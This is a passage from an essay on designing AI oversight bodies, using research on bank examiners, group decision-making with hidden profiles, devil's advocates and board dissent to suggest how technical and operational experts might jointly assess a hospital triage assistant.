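The number of regulators doesn't explain the American results. In the rotation, one supervisor led each examination and both used the same rating system, yet their ratings differed. After the OTS closed, there were fewer federal bank supervisors, but thrifts were supervised more strictly. Adding a regulator could still help, as it does in the economists' models of capture, but it may help very little if the new regulator has weak incentives or little access to information.

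The effects of incentives are harder to separate from those of staff. The rotation shows convincingly that federal and state supervisors behaved differently, but the evidence for why is weaker because it comes from comparing states and economic conditions. The link with unemployment suggests that incentives mattered most. The transfer of the thrifts points the same way, because many OTS examiners moved to the OCC and FDIC along with the banks. If supervision became stricter while many of the examiners stayed the same, their new managers, methods and incentives probably explain much of the change. The examiners may also have received better training, so greater skill could be part of the explanation.

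For AI oversight, this is a warning that operational experts given their own office may bring priorities as well as knowledge. A health authority that oversees the triage assistant may also be responsible for keeping the emergency department open. If withdrawing the assistant would mean closing beds, the authority's staff might judge the error rate more leniently, as state supervisors judged banks more leniently when unemployment was high. Their concern about beds is legitimate and should affect what the regulator does, but not the estimate of how many urgent patients the assistant misses. The regulator could therefore require both offices to agree on that estimate before anyone discusses beds.

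Agarwal and colleagues recommend "tripwires" that let a more distant supervisor step in, especially in hard times and at large banks. In the hospital's case, a rise in missed urgent patients could automatically bring in an outside team. A regulator could also copy the rotation by sending its two offices to similar hospitals in an order fixed in advance and comparing their ratings. If one office consistently rates understaffed hospitals more leniently, the regulator could measure the bias and correct for it.

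## Committees: what research shows about mixed expertise and dissent

Instead of using separate offices, an oversight body can have its technical and operational experts decide together on one committee. This works only if the members tell each other what they know. Psychologists have been testing whether groups do this since 1985, mostly with students, and the groups have often failed to discuss the facts they most needed. Other researchers have studied company boards, where members have money and reputations at stake but researchers can't control the conditions.

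### Facts that only one member knows

Suppose three members of a hospital committee have to decide whether to keep using the triage assistant at night. There are seven reasons to stop and four to continue, all equally important. Every member knows the four reasons to continue and the same one reason to stop. Each also knows two reasons to stop that the others don't. All three therefore arrive with four reasons to continue and three to stop, and favour continuing. If they pooled their knowledge, they would have seven reasons to stop and four to continue.

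Psychologists call this a hidden profile, because nobody can see which option is best until the members share what each of them alone knows. To change sides, a member here has to hear at least two new reasons to stop. Suppose each member has a 40% chance of mentioning each fact they know. A fact that all three know will come up 78% of the time, because any of them can raise it, but a fact that only one member knows will come up 40% of the time. Each member then has a 52% chance of hearing enough to change their mind. People also tend to bring up facts that support the option they already prefer. If that halved the chance of mentioning a reason to stop, the 52% chance would fall to 18%.

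Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose a student president from three imaginary candidates. The best candidate had eight positive attributes, and his rivals had four each. When every student read all the information, 83% of 18 groups chose him. In another 38 groups, each student read about all of his weaknesses but only two of his eight strengths, though each group had all eight between them. Only 18% of these groups chose him.

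Discussion did not correct the students' first impressions. About 23% of those with partial information preferred the best candidate beforehand, and about 19% did afterwards. The seven groups that chose him all included at least two students who had favoured him from the start. The researchers had warned everyone that other members might have different information, so a general reminder evidently isn't enough.

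Later experiments mostly found the same problem. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* (Sharika, Thaikkandi and Platt, 2024) cites a meta-analysis of 65 studies by Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012). In it, groups with a hidden profile, meaning that information was scattered among their members, were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had full information. Ratios like this usually compare odds. If 80% of fully informed groups solved a problem (odds of 4 to 1), a third of the groups with scattered information would solve it (odds of 1 to 2).

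In Sharika and colleagues' experiment, 23 of 44 groups chose the right candidate for a university post. The successful groups didn't talk for reliably longer than the others. How closely members' heart rates moved together predicted success better than members' ratings of how well the team had worked. A committee's feeling that a meeting went well may therefore be a poor guide to whether it heard everything.

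Groups can choose badly even when their members have something at stake. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, the researchers paid participants for good choices and made sure they all wanted the same things, but most groups still chose an inferior option. Professional training doesn't remove the tendency to focus on shared information. In *Diagnosing groups*, Larson, Christensen and colleagues (1996) asked teams of three physicians to diagnose two hypothetical patients. The physicians were more likely to discuss information they all had, and they brought it up earlier.

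None of these experiments compares a committee with two separate offices. They compare groups in which everyone has all the information with groups in which each person has only part of it, and no agency can give all its staff the knowledge of both an engineer and a nurse. Separate offices could lose the same facts, because a nurse who doesn't think the night shift is worth mentioning in a meeting probably won't put it in a report. The experiments give good reason to doubt that staff in a mixed office will share what they know unprompted, but they don't show that staff in separate offices would share more.

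### Telling members who knows what

One remedy is to tell a group which member knows most about what. Stasser et al. (1995), in *Expert Roles and Information Exchange During Discussion*, had groups of three read a murder mystery in which each member had extra clues about one suspect. Groups that were told who had extra clues about which suspect mentioned more of the clues that only one person knew and were more likely to identify the murderer. Telling each member privately that they would learn more about a particular suspect had no such benefit. Members apparently need to know what to expect from each other.

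For the triage committee, "clinical representative" may be too vague a title. The chair could introduce the nurse as the person who knows how staff use the assistant on each shift, and the evaluator as the person who knows which patients it misjudges. The chair should also ask each of them questions. In the experiment reported in *The Impact of Experts on Information Sharing During Group Discussion* (Franz and Larson, 2002), experts the group had identified contributed more themselves but didn't draw more out of the other members.

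It is less clear how many people need to know who the experts are. In an experiment described by Social Science Space, groups with one better-informed member discussed unique information much more thoroughly when a majority knew who that member was. But *Why your team should appoint a "meta-knowledge" champion* (Fradera, 2014) describes a study of 112 three-student teams in which specialists did better when one person knew everybody's area of expertise than when that knowledge was spread thinly across the team. The two results are compatible, because a group can easily remember one expert, but keeping track of several specialists is harder. A large AI regulator could have one person keep track of who knows what and still introduce the members of each committee properly.

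Naming experts can backfire if they compete. In *Assigned experts with competitive goals withhold information in group decision making*, Toma, Vasiljevic and colleagues (2013) asked 48 groups of three French students to work out who had caused a road accident. They told half the groups to find the best answer together. They gave the other half the same joint task, but added that it was important to be the first in the group to propose the solution.

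| Private facts that groups mentioned | Experts not named | Experts named |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative groups | 83% | 93% |
| Competitive groups | 63% | 45% |

The drop in competitive groups narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, so it could be due to chance. Competition had a much larger effect. About 91% of cooperative groups found the right answer, compared with 4% of competitive ones, whether or not the researchers had named the experts.

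This result exposes a weakness in the economists' argument for rewarding two advocates who want opposite decisions, because such rewards also give each advocate a reason to withhold anything that helps the other side. If an agency promoted engineers for winning arguments against nurses, both groups might research thoroughly but share very little of what they found. The agency would do better to credit both groups for every fault the committee finds, whoever finds it.

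The wording of the task matters too. In *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups*, students again discussed a murder mystery. Of the groups that believed they had enough evidence to identify the murderer, 67% did so, compared with 35% of the groups that believed the evidence was insufficient and they could only make a judgement. An AI committee could similarly assume that the file contains a serious fault and look for it before asking whether the system is safe enough. That would probably produce more false alarms, which the study couldn't measure because there was always a murderer to find.

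Groups that advise a single decision-maker may pay more attention to what only one member knows than groups that must reach a consensus do, according to the National Communication Association. That is a point in favour of a mixed team that reports to one head and doesn't have to agree, provided that the head reads the dissenting advice as well as the team's recommendation.

### Groups that start out disagreeing

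Disagreement did not help groups choose the best candidate in an experiment by Stasser and Titus, though it might have brought out more of what members knew by giving them a reason to keep talking. Stasser and Titus tried to create disagreement by giving half of each group information that favoured one weak candidate and the other half information that favoured another. Of these groups, 12% found the best candidate, compared with 24% of the groups steered towards a single weak candidate, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

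Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues ran a better test in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006). Participants chose an airline pilot from four applicants. The best applicant had seven good points and three bad ones, while each of the others had four good and six bad. But each participant read a version of this information in which the weaker applicants looked better. The researchers asked everyone for their own choice before using the answers to form groups of three. They analysed 135 groups.

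| Members' choices before the discussion | Groups | Groups that chose the best applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone had full information | 19 | 100% |
| All preferred the same weaker applicant | 28 | 7% |
| They disagreed, and all were wrong | 46 | 26% |
| They disagreed, and one was right | 42 | 62% |

Groups whose members disagreed talked for about 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71% of the available information, compared with about 15 minutes and 54% for groups whose members agreed. The result was the same whether one member disagreed with two others or all three had different favourites.

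The evidence that groups benefit from having a member who is right is strong, but the evidence that disagreement helps when everyone is wrong is weaker. Only two of the 28 groups that agreed found the best applicant, and if one more had, the difference between them and the groups that disagreed would not have been statistically significant. The researchers also couldn't assign opinions at random. Participants who saw the best applicant's merits from the start had no more information than the others, but they may have been more careful readers or better at arguing.

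Decisions had to be unanimous, so every member effectively had a veto. The veto didn't help the groups that agreed on the wrong applicant, because nobody in them saw a reason to use it.

The evaluators and nurses in the triage example have very different jobs, but both are satisfied with the assistant. As a committee, they would start out in agreement, like the groups with the 7% success rate. An agency that wants disagreement can't assume that hiring from two professions will produce it. It could ask each member to write down a preferred decision, with reasons, before the meeting. If they all agree, the chair could look for someone who disagrees.

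### Real dissenters and devil's advocates

When nobody disagrees, organisations sometimes appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the group's preferred option, whatever they think of it themselves. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite reviews that found such techniques improve group decisions. Psychologists have also tested whether an assigned objector works as well as a sincere one.

Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment that isolates the effect of a dissenter's sincerity. Each participant joined three other people to discuss how much compensation to award in a legal case. The researchers had written the other three people's arguments in advance. Two of them agreed with the participant that the amount should be low. In some sessions the third argued for a high amount, either as a real opinion or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's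 advocate. The arguments were identical in both cases, so any difference in the participants' thinking had to come from whether they believed the dissenter meant it.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, found that a real dissenter prompted better results, measured by the number and quality of solutions people came up with, than any of three kinds of devil's advocate. Participants knew that one kind disagreed with the position they were arguing and that another agreed with it, but didn't know what the third really thought. The paper also reports that in earlier work, a devil's advocate had mainly led people to think of more support for their original view.

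Even a devil's advocate who sincerely held the assigned position was less effective, so being assigned the role seems to have been enough to weaken the effect. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth explains that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending. She also says that a challenge to a unanimous majority frees people to think for themselves even if the challenger is wrong.

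Schulz-Hardt and colleagues point out that more solutions and more varied thinking don't guarantee a better decision. They also warn that reading a dissenting opinion on one's own may differ from arguing with a dissenter in a group. The evidence that sincere dissent changes how people think is therefore stronger than the evidence that it leads them to the right answer.

### An office whose job is to object

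Product managers can treat a separate safety office as a devil's advocate even when its staff sincerely believe their objections. They can discount an objection by telling themselves that objecting is the office's job, which is easier when the office objects to nearly everything.

Suppose one in ten AI systems has a serious fault. If an office objects to 80% of the faulty systems and 20% of the sound ones, its objection raises the chance that a system is faulty from 10% to 31%. If it objects to every faulty system but also to 90% of the sound ones, its objection raises the chance only to 11%, so a manager who ignores the objection will be right almost nine times out of ten.

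The office therefore needs to be able to approve a system, and others need to see it do so. If its head gets credit only for blocking releases, colleagues have good reason to discount its objections. Staffing the office with people who have doubts about a particular system is also better than rotating the duty of objecting among people who don't. NASA's formal dissent process has this advantage because it starts with an engineer who disagrees.

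A safety office with its own tests and access to incident records can also bring the group facts that nobody else has. The devil's advocates in these experiments couldn't do this, because they had the same arguments as the sincere dissenters and no evidence of their own. Managers who suspect the office of objecting out of habit can still check a table of errors or visit the night shift. An independent office without the means to investigate can do little more than object, as happened with the shuttle programme's safety staff.

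### Financial experts and risk managers at banks

Bank boards offer a real-world test of whether expert overseers make an organisation safer. Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014), in *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance*, studied independent directors of US banks around the 2007–2008 financial crisis. Before the crisis, banks with more financial experts among these directors took more risk and performed slightly better, though the link with performance was weak. Once the crisis began, they performed clearly worse.

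This doesn't prove that the experts caused the risk-taking. A bank that planned to expand into complicated investments would have had good reason to recruit directors who understood them. The researchers found that the results weren't driven by powerful chief executives choosing experts to approve whatever they wanted, but other explanations remain possible.

If the experts did encourage risk, they may still have been doing their jobs, because directors are supposed to look after shareholders, who gain when a risky investment succeeds and can't lose more than their stake when it fails. Experts may also approve more risk because their understanding of it makes it look manageable. Technical members of a body like OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could do the same, so it matters whose losses they are supposed to prevent as well as what they know.

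Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, built an index of how strong and independent risk management was at more than 70 of the largest US bank holding companies. The index included whether a bank had a chief risk officer, how that officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how experienced the board's risk committee was. Banks that scored higher before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans and smaller extreme losses during it. Between 1995 and 2010, banks with a higher score in one year also tended to have lower risk the next.

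Because the index was measured first, the later losses can't have caused the scores. But cautious banks may both appoint strong risk officers and avoid dangerous loans, which can make the officers look more effective than they are. In an invented example, 50 banks are cautious and 50 are bold. Strong risk officers work at 40 of the cautious banks and 10 of the bold ones, but have no effect. If 10% of cautious banks and 30% of bold ones suffer heavy losses, the rate will be 14% among banks with strong officers and 26% among the rest, so the officers will seem to have nearly halved the risk.

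The bias could also run the other way, since a bank that expects trouble may strengthen its risk management. The study is decent evidence that independent risk managers help, but it is weaker than the evidence from the rotation of bank examiners, where a fixed schedule determined who examined which bank.

Financial experts and risk officers both understand banking, but financial experts were associated with more risk and risk officers with less. The most obvious difference is their duties. For an AI regulator, this suggests that giving operational experts a clear responsibility for preventing harm may matter more than how many of them sit on the board. However, the two studies measured different things, so they can't establish how much of the contrast comes from the duties.

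### Directors who vote against management

*Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors* (Jiang, Wan and Zhao, 2016) uses records of how individual directors voted at Chinese public companies between 2004 and 2012. Most companies elsewhere keep such votes private. The records let the researchers compare directors on the same board voting on the same proposal, so differences between companies or proposals can't explain why one director objected and another didn't.

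Directors with more reason to care about their future careers, judged by their age and reputation, were more likely to dissent. Those who dissented later gained more seats on other boards and were less likely to be punished by regulators. This complicates the usual worry that overseers hoping for another job will be captured, since that hope can make them tougher if future employers value independence and can see who showed it.

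The comparison within boards is strong evidence about who dissents but weaker evidence about what dissent achieves. The researchers found that dissent improved how companies were run, mainly because shareholders, lenders and regulators reacted to it. But directors may object most at companies where outsiders are already becoming suspicious, so some of the later improvement might have come without the dissent.

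If the benefit of dissent comes mostly from how outsiders react to it, an AI oversight committee that keeps its votes secret loses much of that benefit. But if every vote is published, members may find it harder to change their minds after taking a public position. The committee could discuss a system in private and publish the final votes with each dissenter's reasons, leaving out details that would help someone misuse the system. Evaluators who hope to work at an AI company could still have a career incentive to stay silent unless they have other possible employers.

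### From students and directors to AI overseers

An AI committee has some advantages over the students, who were mostly strangers meeting once, often had to work from memory, and usually finished in under half an hour. Overseers can exchange files, visit a hospital and meet again the next week. They also learn each other's strengths, though only if they find out who was right. *When Power and Expertise Collide, How Do Groups Decide?* (2024) reports that accurate feedback on performance improved people's ability to recognise expertise. A committee could provide this feedback by recording each member's prediction and comparing it with what happened after release.

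Low-ranking committee members face a disadvantage that most of the students didn't. A night nurse in a meeting with a chief scientist, for example, may assume that the outcome is already settled. In the same 2024 research, people who knew that decision-making power hadn't gone to the best performers thought the arrangement was less fair and expected less success. The researchers suspect that this leads to worse decisions, but those two studies measured expectations, not the quality of decisions.

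Interface faults are also harder to find than the best candidate in a hidden profile. In the experiments, each good point counts in a candidate's favour by itself, and participants know that everything on their sheet is relevant. In the triage example, neither the error rates nor the nurses' night-time habit looks alarming alone, so a member could hear about both and still not connect them. The laboratory results may therefore overstate how often a committee would find this kind of fault, even if overseers share more information than students do.

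A shared form could help with that. The evaluators would list every condition that must hold for their error rates to be acceptable, such as a nurse reviewing each recommendation. The nurses would record when a condition fails, so neither group would have to guess what the other finds important.

Regulators could also run the missing experiment themselves. They could take the files from past AI incidents, remove the outcomes, and divide the facts between technical and operational staff. Some groups would work as one committee and others as two offices that exchange reports. If one arrangement found the fault 60% of the time and the other 40%, regulators would need about 97 groups under each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is too many for most AI regulators to assemble alone, but several could run the same exercise and combine their results.
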